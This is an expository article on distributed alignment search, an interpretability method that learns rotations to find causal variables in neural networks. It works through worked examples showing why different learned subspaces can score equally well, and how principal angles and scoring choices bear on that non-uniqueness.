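# Rotational indeterminacy in learned subspace explanations of neural networks

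## How do researchers find a variable inside a neural network by learning a rotation?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for locating the information that a trained neural network uses at an intermediate step of a task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be carrying out and picks one intermediate quantity in it, called a causal variable. Gradient descent, the stepwise reduction of error also used to train networks, then finds a part of the network's internal state that can stand in for that variable.

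Their main example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is a row of four objects, and the right answer is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is True if both pairs match or neither does. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are True, while A, B, C, C is False. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Another algorithm carries the identity of x1 forward unchanged and makes all its comparisons in the last step. Both algorithms get every answer right, so researchers have to look inside a network to tell which one describes it better.

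### Hidden states, subspaces and rotations

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of n numbers, called the hidden state. Each position in the list is a neuron. A language model computes one hidden state per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input.

There is little reason to expect a variable to sit in one neuron, or in a small group that does nothing else, because the next layer computes weighted sums of neurons. It can use a variable encoded as a weighted sum of many neurons just as easily as one that has a neuron to itself. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, stress that individual neurons help represent several concepts at once. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the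 Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, that all features are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, while the weak version is hard to refute.

With only two neurons, each hidden state can be plotted as a point, with the first neuron's value on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace. A rotation turns the axes while the points stay where they are, so each point gets new coordinates but lengths and angles do not change. In n dimensions, an orthogonal matrix represents the rotation (the term also covers reflections), and a subspace may be a line, a plane or a flat set of any higher dimension k through the origin.

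Geiger and colleagues give a toy network of this size. It takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so (1, 0) lands at (0.94, 0.34), (0, 1) lands at (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) lands at (0.60, 1.28). The network answers True when the two neurons' values sum to more than 1.8. It is always right, but neither neuron holds p or q. Turning the axes by the same 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly p and the second exactly q.

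### Swapping part of a state

To test whether part of a hidden state plays the role of a variable in an algorithm, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input and record the hidden state. Then they run it on a base input, replace that part of the hidden state with its recorded values, and compute the remaining layers. They also run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has for the source input. If the part corresponds to the variable, the network and the algorithm should produce the same output.

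In the toy network, suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1) and the variable is p. Replacing p with its source value gives the algorithm p = 1 and q = 1, so it predicts True. Swapping the first neuron gives the state (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is below 1.8, so the network outputs False. Swapping the first coordinate along the rotated axes gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum of 1.88 is above 1.8, so the network outputs True, which shows that the first swap failed because of the choice of axes.

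The general version needs one formula. Let b be the base state and s the source state, and let P be a matrix with n rows and k orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and stands at right angles to the others. These columns span the subspace. The new state is

b + PPᵀ(s − b).

The matrix PPᵀ projects onto the subspace, keeping only the part of the difference between source and base that lies in it. The part of the base state orthogonal to the subspace doesn't change. In the toy network, P is the single column (0.94, 0.34). Using (1, 0) as the source instead of (1, 1) would give the same new state, because the projection discards the difference in q.

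This is the same as rotating, swapping and rotating back. P and the remaining n − k columns, Q, together form an orthogonal matrix. Along the new axes, a state h has coordinates Pᵀh and Qᵀh. Taking the first set from the source s and the second from the base b, then rotating back, gives PPᵀs + QQᵀb. This equals the formula above because PPᵀ + QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The invertible function applied before the swap is called the alignment map. Ordinary DAS restricts it to rotations, but non-linear maps are also possible.

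### The search, step by step

In the toy network one can read the right angle off the weights. In a real network nobody knows it, and DAS learns it.

The researcher first chooses an algorithm and one of its variables, such as whether the left pair is equal in the equality task. The researcher then chooses the dimension k and a location, which is a layer and, in a language model, also a token position. DAS does not set these, so in practice people try many combinations and compare the scores.

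For each pair of base and source inputs, the researcher then runs the algorithm with the variable swapped and uses its output as the training label. Suppose the base is A, A, B, B and the source is C, D, E, E. The left two letters match in the base but not in the source, so after the swap the algorithm compares "no match" on the left with "match" on the right and returns False instead of True. The choice of pairs matters because if base and source agree on the variable, the swap doesn't change the algorithm's output, and a direction with no effect on the network's output would pass. In the addition task of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by choosing half of the pairs so that the output always has to change.

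Training starts with random orthonormal columns in P. For each pair, the program performs the swap, completes the network's computation, and measures the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. Gradient descent then adjusts P to lower the loss, keeping the columns orthonormal and the network's weights frozen. The original implementation learned the full n-by-n rotation, but only k columns are necessary, and Huang and colleagues use this in RAVEL. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional state, that means learning about a thousand numbers instead of 262,000.

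Finally, the researcher computes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that the search has not used. IIA is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 pairs for training and 19,200 for testing. Guessing scores about 0.5 on this task because the two answers are equally common.

Choosing k by trial is tedious: a state of 1,024 numbers allows 1,024 values. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the problem with Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. Number the rotated coordinates from 1 to n and give the variable a stretch of them between two movable boundaries, l and u. During training, coordinate i of the source enters the swap with the weight

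sigmoid((i − l)/β) × sigmoid((u − i)/β),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Well inside the stretch the weight is near 1 and well outside it is near 0. Because the edges are soft, gradient descent can slide them. The program shrinks β as training goes on, which sharpens the edges, and for the final evaluation it rounds every weight to 0 or 1. The width of the stretch is k.

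Wu and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, on the task of determining whether a price lay between two bounds. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. Two candidate algorithms that check the price against one or both bounds reached an IIA at or above that level. Two others, one using the interval's midpoint and the other treating the interval as a single unit, peaked at about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

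### What the first experiments found

For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to perfect accuracy and then searched each layer. The first-layer scores were as follows, with k counted separately for each variable.

| Neurons in the layer | k | Both equalities | Left equality only | Identity of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
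| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

These are accuracies on the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. When the search was limited to groups of neurons instead of rotated axes, the score for both equalities was 0.60 by brute force and 0.73 for the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one. Accuracy in the column for the identity of x1 stays at chance, so the method can reject a hypothesis. The perfect score deserves some caution because the layer has 16 neurons and each of the two variables gets eight dimensions. The two subspaces therefore fill the layer completely, and the search only had to find a good way to split it in half.

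Geiger and colleagues also searched inside the subspaces they had found. Within the one for left equality, a search for the identity of x1 scored only 0.50 to 0.51, which suggests that the network had discarded the objects' identities and kept only whether they were equal. The result was different for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A subspace of its ninth layer had an IIA of 1.00 when treated as the variable "this word entails that one", but half of that subspace had an IIA of 0.98 when treated as the identity of a single word. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" holding two word identities and that the network had not yet computed the relation between them at that point, so the first description was wrong despite its perfect IIA.

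Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the experiment as a sign that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, though the above-chance IIA in the large networks does not fit that interpretation well.

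### DAS in 2026

DAS is now in routine use, and it did best among the methods for locating variables on the MIB benchmark. It averaged 74% across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B for the position of the right answer in school science questions, against 47% for replacing the whole hidden state. Its best layer reached only 65% for the carried one in two-digit addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how the same model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Swapping an eight-dimensional subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, and such swaps worked almost every time just before a particular step in layer 18. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, found 16-dimensional subspaces for whether a phrase is metaphorical, with an IIA of about 0.8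 in two mid-sized models, and used them to steer what models wrote. Much of the other work is linguistic. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses one-dimensional subspaces, trained separately at each layer and word position, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to the choice of pronouns. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), on phrases that block certain kinds of question, repeats every search from five random starting points.

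### The question of a second answer

Researchers repeat the search because gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution, and which solution it reaches depends on where it starts. Geiger and colleagues ran three searches per experiment and reported the best score, as did Wu and colleagues. The best score does not show whether the three runs ended in the same subspace.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the scoring rule, IIA, uses only the algorithm's output after a swap, not its variables or inner workings. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that matching the algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network, even when the search allows only rotations.

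Suppose a researcher finds an eight-dimensional subspace for the starting month, with an IIA close to 1, and is ready to report that the model represents the month there. She runs the search again from a different initialization, or with other pairs or another k, and gets a different subspace with the same score. The second result could be the same finding in different coordinates or a competing one, so it is unclear what she has learned about the network.

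## When do two rotations give the same explanation?

The simplest possibility is that the researcher's two runs found the same subspace but with different axes. The two matrices P may then look very different, although every swap gives the same result.

Turning the k columns of P among themselves replaces P with PR, where R is any k-by-k orthogonal matrix. The swap uses P only through the product PPᵀ, and

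(PR)(PR)ᵀ = PRRᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ,

because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The new state b + PPᵀ(s − b) is therefore the same for every base and source, and so are the network's output, the loss and the IIA. Turning the n − k unused columns Q among themselves makes no difference either, since QQᵀ stays the same.

In three dimensions, one run might return the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another might return (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Both pairs span the same plane, so a swap using either pair replaces the first two numbers of the state and keeps the third.

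### Axes inside a subspace

DAS gives no support for naming individual axes inside a learned subspace. Suppose the researcher plots hidden states along the first column of her eight-dimensional month subspace and finds that it separates summer from winter. The states may really differ in this way, but nothing in the training favoured this column. Another run could return the same subspace with the contrast spread over all eight columns. The problem disappears only when the subspace has one dimension (k = 1), and even then the sign of the axis is arbitrary.

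When DAS searches for two variables at once, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates. Geiger and colleagues note that assigning the first block to one variable and the next block to the other loses no generality. Rotating the axes within a block leaves the swap unchanged, but mixing the two blocks changes it. Boundless DAS is a partial exception because its blocks have soft edges, and rotating the axes near those edges affects the swap until the final rounding.

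A claim about a smaller part of the subspace needs its own test, like the second search that Geiger and colleagues ran inside the BERT subspace. Feucht and colleagues instead studied how Llama represents sums by training linear probes, which are weighted sums of neurons fitted to a target, to follow sine and cosine waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They measured how far the probes overlapped with the DAS subspaces, then pushed hidden states along the probe directions and checked that the answers changed as predicted. This evidence for the probe directions doesn't depend on the order of the DAS columns.

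*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes DAS as a method for reasoning about equivalence classes, which are sets of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. All choices of axes for a given subspace belong to the same class, so reporting the subspace instead of the rotation matrix loses nothing.

### Counting what is left

A rotation of three-dimensional space takes three numbers to specify, but a line through the origin takes only two, such as the latitude and longitude of a point where it meets a globe. The third number is the angle by which the other two axes turn around the line, and it has no effect on a swap along that line.

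An n-by-n orthogonal matrix has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters. Its first column has n entries but must have length 1, which leaves n − 1 free. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves n − 2, and so on. Changing the basis within the subspace accounts for k(k − 1)/2 of these parameters, and changing it within the orthogonal complement accounts for (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2. Subtracting both leaves k(n − k), the number of parameters that specify a k-dimensional subspace.

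For n = 4,096 and k = 16, the rotation has 8,386,560 parameters and the subspace has 65,280. The remaining parameters, more than 99% of the total, only relabel the same subspace. Learning only the k columns of P, as Huang and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues do, removes nearly all of this redundancy, but 120 redundant parameters remain because the 16 columns can still be rotated among themselves.

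The same freedom exists whenever a result depends on a matrix only through the matrix's product with its own transpose. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) gives the same formula, m(m − 1)/2, for a block of m hidden causes in a statistical model. Factor analysts use rules such as varimax to choose among equivalent axes. Another approach is to work with subspaces from the start. The set of all k-dimensional subspaces is a Grassmann manifold, and *Data-Adaptive Grassmann Manifold Representations for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment* (2026) uses it to align maps of gene activity, so the choice of axes does not matter.

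The 65,280 parameters describe the space that DAS searches. The network and the data determine how many of the subspaces in that space pass the test.

### Oblique swaps

Ordinary DAS makes the extra assumption that the kept part of the state is perpendicular to the swapped part, so choosing one determines the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form in which the parts only have to be perpendicular after the alignment map. If the map is a rotation, they are also perpendicular in the original state. With other linear maps, they may not be perpendicular there, in which case the swap is oblique.

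Suppose a network stores two variables p and q in the state (p + 0.6q, 0.8q). Changing p moves the state along (1, 0), and changing q moves it along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions are not perpendicular. The base has p = 0 and q = 1, so its state is (0.6, 0.8). The source has p = 1 and q = 0, so its state is (1, 0). Replacing only the base's p with the source's should give (1.6, 0.8). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0.8) instead, because that coordinate also includes 0.6q.

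An oblique swap computes p for each state as the first number minus 0.75 times the second, which gives 0 for the base and 1 for the source. It then moves the base by the difference along (1, 0), to (1.6, 0.8). No perpendicular swap produces the correct state for every pair, because its line would have to be parallel to (1, 0) and perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), and no line is both. A perpendicular swap could still have perfect IIA if the later layers turned its slightly wrong states into the right answers.

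In general, the new state is

b + PWᵀ(s − b), where WᵀP is the identity matrix.

An oblique swap uses W to read the variable and P to set the directions in which the state moves. Setting W = P gives ordinary DAS. Choosing the kept part separately adds k(n − k) parameters, for a total of 2k(n − k).

| n | k | Rotation | Subspace | Oblique swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 8,386,560 | 4,095 | 8,190 |
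| 4,096 | 16 | 8,386,560 | 65,280 | 130,560 |
| 4,096 | 2,137 | 8,386,560 | 4,186,383 | 8,372,766 |

There is no obvious reason why a network's variables would lie at right angles, and whether they do depends on how each neuron is scaled. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a ReLU layer, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs the same but changes which directions are perpendicular.

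Sutter and colleagues went beyond rotations with a map that rotates the state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. They swap the first of the two resulting coordinates. This class allows every one-dimensional oblique swap, because the vector used to read the variable and the vector along which the state moves always lie in a common plane. Sutter and colleagues nonetheless call it only marginally more expressive than rotations.

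### Spare dimensions

The last row of the table is a real case from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. The learned subspaces took up 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions in two versions of a model, about half the state, although the carry has only two values. Neither subspace worked reliably on held-out problems.

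A subspace that is too large can include directions that don't affect the test result. Suppose a subspace passes the test and the researcher adds one more direction, perpendicular to the rest. If the source and base never differ along this direction, including it in the swap changes nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that a high-dimensional state is likely to have many directions that barely vary with the variable in question. If the added direction is instead disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output, swapping it changes the state but not the answer.

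Inside each feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, a weight matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 input dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the block's output. If the variable needs one direction perpendicular to all of these and the researcher sets k = 16, the other 15 directions can span any 15-dimensional subspace of the 2,304. It takes 34,335 parameters to specify that subspace, and every choice gives the same score.

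So a good score at a large k doesn't show that the variable needs that many dimensions. Feucht and colleagues tried every k up to 8, or up to 16 on harder tasks, and the largest usually did best, as one would expect if extra dimensions can always be filler. Extra dimensions may also do harm that IIA on one variable does not detect. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces with 32 to 2,048 dimensions on facts about cities and other entities. Larger subspaces were generally better at changing the intended fact, such as a city's continent, but worse at leaving other facts, such as its language, unchanged.

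Filler also stops being harmless when a single direction mixes disconnected and dormant components. A direction is dormant if ordinary inputs do not change the activation along it, but changing that activation would change the output. Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden neurons to illustrate this. It takes a number x, computes the state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, so its output is x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output.

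With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, a successful swap should make the output 5. The diagonal is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the axes of the first two neurons.

| Swapped part | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and third neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
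| Diagonal | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Diagonal and third neuron | (3, 2, 5) | 9 |

Source and base differ along the diagonal because they differ in the first neuron. Swapping the diagonal therefore also changes the second neuron, pushing it to 2, a value it never has on ordinary inputs. This swap gives the right output for every pair of numbers. But swapping the plane of the first two neurons, which contains the diagonal, has no effect on the output, so a subspace can pass while a larger one that contains it fails. Swapping the third neuron alone also works, but swapping it together with the diagonal does not.

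The third neuron and the diagonal both have a perfect score, and they are at right angles to each other. This non-uniqueness matters because no relabelling turns one into the other.

### Comparing two learned subspaces

To find out which kind she has, the researcher needs a comparison that does not depend on the choice of axes in either subspace, such as principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If A and B are matrices with orthonormal columns that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of AᵀB.

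Suppose the first run returns a matrix A with columns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the second returns a matrix B with columns (0.71, 0.42, 0.57, 0) and (−0.71, 0.42, 0.57, 0). Comparing the columns pair by pair gives angles of 45 and 65 degrees, but these don't measure the difference between the two planes, because the choice of basis for each plane is arbitrary. The matrix AᵀB has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.42, 0.42), and its singular values are 1 and 0.6. The principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees, so the planes share one line and differ in their other direction.

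Researchers usually reduce the angles to one number. Feucht and colleagues average the cosines, which gives 0.8 here. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), citing Björck and Golub (1973), averages the squared cosines, which gives 0.68.

Whether 0.68 is high depends on the dimensions. *Keep It CALM* (2026) gives the average squared cosine for two random k-dimensional subspaces in n dimensions as k/n. For planes, this is 0.5 in four dimensions, where 0.68 is unremarkable, and about 0.0005 in 4,096 dimensions, where 0.68 would be far above chance. Random subspaces of such large spaces are almost perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured an average angle of about 88.7 degrees in roughly 4,000 dimensions. The chance level also depends on whether the cosines are squared before averaging. For k = 16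 and n = 4,096, it is 0.004 for squared cosines and about 0.05 for plain cosines.

When k is small, overlap between subspaces can easily exceed the random baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that subspaces for a model's persona overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones, but subspaces for writing style overlapped even more. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adds a second baseline, subspaces from independently trained models. When k is very large, some overlap is unavoidable. For example, any two subspaces of 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space share at least 143 dimensions.

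Spare dimensions cause the opposite problem. Suppose two 16-dimensional subspaces share the one direction that produces the causal effect, but their other 15 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. One principal angle has a cosine of 1 and the rest have cosines close to 0, so the average squared cosine is only about 0.07 and the subspaces look almost unrelated. The full list of principal angles reveals the shared direction, and swapping activations along that direction alone tests whether the other dimensions contribute to the effect.

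## How many different subspaces can fit equally well?

In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the third neuron and the diagonal both pass the test, and so do infinitely many other directions. The network is small enough that a researcher can find them all by hand. Which directions pass depends on how she scores a swap and which inputs she uses, in this network and in large ones.

### One number per direction

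The network's input weights are (1, 0, 1), which give the hidden state (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1).

Take a base and a source whose inputs differ by δ. Their states differ by δ(1, 0, 1). A swap along a unit vector v = (v1, v2, v3) moves the base state along v by the projection of that difference onto v, which is δ(v1 + v3). Each unit of movement along v changes the output by 2v2 + v3. The swap therefore changes the output by

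(v1 + v3)(2v2 + v3) δ.

We call the product of the two brackets the factor of v. A perfect swap changes the output by exactly δ, so its factor is 1. A factor of 0 leaves the output unchanged, and a factor above 1 moves it past its value on the source.

| Direction | v1 + v3 | 2v2 + v3 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron, (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
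| Diagonal, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Input weights, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Output weights, (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 1 |
| (8, 2, 3)/√77 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1 |
| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | 1.15 | 1.81 | 2.08 |

Disconnected directions, such as the first neuron, have 2v2 + v3 = 0. Dormant directions, such as the second neuron, have v1 + v3 = 0 but 2v2 + v3 ≠ 0. Both kinds have a factor of 0.

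The diagonal works because it gets one bracket from each of these two neurons. For a direction in their plane at an angle α from the first neuron, the factor is sin 2α. This peaks at 1 when α is 45°, so the diagonal is the only direction in that plane that gives the exact answer. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction has the strongest effect when the two are weighted equally.

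### All the exact solutions

To find every direction with a factor of 1, set the product equal to v1² + v2² + v3², which is 1 for a unit vector. The terms rearrange to

(v1 − v2)² = v3(v1 + 2v2).

The solutions are the directions proportional to (1 + 2t, 1 − t, 3t²) for any number t, and the direction of the third neuron, which they approach as t grows. Setting t = 0 gives the diagonal, t = 1 gives the input weights and t = −1/2 gives the output weights. A line in three dimensions has two free parameters and the equation removes one, so the solutions form a closed curve of lines.

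Planes can be exact too. The effects of swapping a plane and swapping the line perpendicular to it add up to 1, the effect of swapping the whole state. A plane is therefore exact when the perpendicular line has an effect of 0, which happens when the plane contains either (1, 0, 1) or (0, 2, 1). This gives two more families of solutions, each with one free parameter.

Whether the third neuron is the real answer and the rest are accidents depends on the axes. Makelov and colleagues rotate the hidden layer so that the old diagonal becomes the first neuron, and adjust the weights to match. The new network computes the state (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and outputs 1.41 times the first neuron plus 1.73 times the third, which is still x. The first neuron now carries the input, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The old third neuron has become (0, −0.82, 0.58), a mixture of the disconnected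 and dormant neurons. They accept that the distinction is artificial in this example. They argue that the objection is weaker for a real language model, where the same construction would need a rotation that mixes the activations of different components.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, challenge the distinction with a different calculation. They split the third neuron into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder parallel to the output weights, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The disconnected part picks up 0.8 of the change in the input and the remainder only 0.2. A swap from 5 into 1 that uses only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the third neuron's effect comes from a disconnected component. The same calculation gives 60% for the diagonal, so the third neuron, supposedly the faithful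 direction, looks worse than the diagonal.

The remainder in this calculation is shorter than a unit vector. The check that Makelov and colleagues propose swaps along the line that the remainder spans, which is the same as rescaling the remainder to length 1. Rescaling closes the gap in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect it to widen the gap. Every direction that is not disconnected has a remainder parallel to (0, 2, 1), and swapping along that line gives a factor of exactly 1. The third neuron and the diagonal both keep their full effect, so this version of the check does not distinguish them either.

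### How the score changes the answer

IIA counts each swap as right or wrong, and in practice researchers seldom require an exact output. Suppose the inputs are +1 and −1, and a swap counts as right if the output has the same sign as the source. With base +1 and source −1, the new output is 1 minus twice the factor, which is negative whenever the factor exceeds 1/2. The opposite pair gives the same condition. Every direction with a factor above 1/2 therefore gets a perfect score, and these directions make up about 39% of all lines through the origin.

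*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a subspace behaviourally binary if it affects later layers only through the sign of its activations. Moving a state within such a subspace changes nothing downstream until a sign flips, so all the states reached before then are equivalent.

A right-or-wrong score also discards partial effects. A direction with a factor of 0.45 fails on both pairs, although it moves the output 90% of the way to zero. Makelov and colleagues therefore prefer a graded score, the fraction by which a swap reduces the logit difference, which is the log odds of the right answer against the wrong one. If several components contribute to the same behavior, each may shift the log odds by half without changing any answer alone. Wu and colleagues reply that a graded score can be high even when the model's answer stays the same. For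 example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the log odds. Both points are fair. The choice of score affects the number of solutions because matching a value is an equation, which removes a dimension from the set of solutions, whereas landing on the right side of a threshold is an inequality, which only makes the set smaller.

Including +10 and −10 among the inputs rules out many of the lines that otherwise fit equally well. With base 10 and source −1, the output is 10 minus 11 times the factor, which is negative only if the factor is above 0.91. With base 10 and source 1, the output is 10 minus 9 times the factor, which is positive only if the factor is below 1.11. About 5% of all lines meet both conditions.

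DAS, however, trains on cross-entropy rather than IIA, because a count of right answers has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy also falls as the network becomes more confident in right answers. If we treat the network's output as the log odds of "positive" against "negative" and return to the inputs +1 and −1, the loss keeps falling as the factor rises. Gradient descent therefore moves past the exact solutions and ends at the direction of about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which has the largest factor, 2.08. Swapping an input of 5 into a base of 1 along this direction gives an output of 9.32.

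This optimum is a single line, and there are no other local optima where the search could get stuck. Searches from a hundred random starts would all find the same line, and it would still overshoot by a factor of two. Agreement between runs shows that the objective has one optimum, but not that the network uses this direction to carry its input. Something similar happens in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trained one-dimensional DAS on the last hidden state before the output, from three random starts per task. After ten passes over the data, the three runs had reached nearly the same direction (a median cosine of 0.995), and patching along it usually had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

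The four inputs also change this result, because swapping 1 into 10 with too large a factor makes the output negative, which increases the loss. Over all pairs of different inputs, cross-entropy is lowest at a factor of about 1.03, which is much closer to the true value. But every direction with that factor has the same loss, so the solutions again form a curve and repeated runs would give different results.

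| Score | Inputs | Best or passing factor | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output | any | 1 | a closed curve |
| Sign of output | ±1 | above 0.5 | 39% of all lines |
| Sign of output | ±1, ±10 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 5% of all lines |
| Cross-entropy | ±1 | 2.08 | one line |
| Cross-entropy | ±1, ±10 | 1.03 | a closed curve |

### The general rule

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a first-order version of this for any network, meaning it holds when the difference between the two states is small enough to ignore its square and higher powers. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the proof.

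They measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer against the base's answer. For one pair, let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient of the log odds at the midpoint between the two states, meaning the list of rates at which the log odds change as each neuron changes. In the three-neuron network, Δ is a multiple of the input weights, and the output weights play the part of w. A swap along a unit vector d moves the state by dᵀΔ along d, and each unit of that movement changes the log odds by about wᵀd. The effect is the product (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ), just as before. Averaged over pairs, it is

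dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

Averaging the two matrices makes M symmetric and doesn't change the product. For the three-neuron network and an input difference of 1, M has the rows (0, 1, 0.5), (1, 0, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1).

A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalues are the scale factors. The squared coordinates of d along these eigenvectors add up to 1, and dᵀMd is the average of the eigenvalues weighted by those squared coordinates. The mean effect of any direction therefore lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The two extremes occur at the corresponding eigenvectors, and turning d gradually from one to the other gives every value in between. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.08, 0 and −1.08.

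The eigenvalues add up to 1 because their sum, called the trace, is the first-order effect of patching the whole state. The separate effects along any full set of perpendicular axes add up to the same total. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together push the output the other way. For example, the factors are 1 for the diagonal, −1 for the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 and 1 for the third neuron. Wu and colleagues liken the network to the computation x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways.

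The rule gives the number of solutions for the two main kinds of objective. If the researcher aims for a particular mean effect, every direction with dᵀMd equal to that target fits equally well. No direction fits if the target is outside the range of the eigenvalues. If the target is strictly inside that range, the solutions have n − 2 free parameters, one fewer than the set of all lines, so a state of 4,096 numbers leaves 4,094. If the researcher instead maximizes the mean effect, the only solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, unless two eigenvalues tie for largest.

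How far this eigenvector overshoots depends on one angle if all pairs share the same direction of w. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the average change of the state, with each pair weighted by the size and sign of its gradient. For angles below 90 degrees, the largest effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of whole-state patching. In the three-neuron network θ is about 72 degrees, which gives 2.08. At 60 degrees the ratio is 1.5, at 80 degrees it is 3.38 and at 85 degrees it is 6.24.

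A large overshoot also allows many different exact solutions. At 80 degrees, a direction matches whole-state patching if 30% of its squared length lies along the top eigenvector and the other 70% lies anywhere in the 4,094 dimensions perpendicular to both w and the average change. The perpendicular part dilutes the excessive effect of the part along the eigenvector. Two such solutions can be at right angles.

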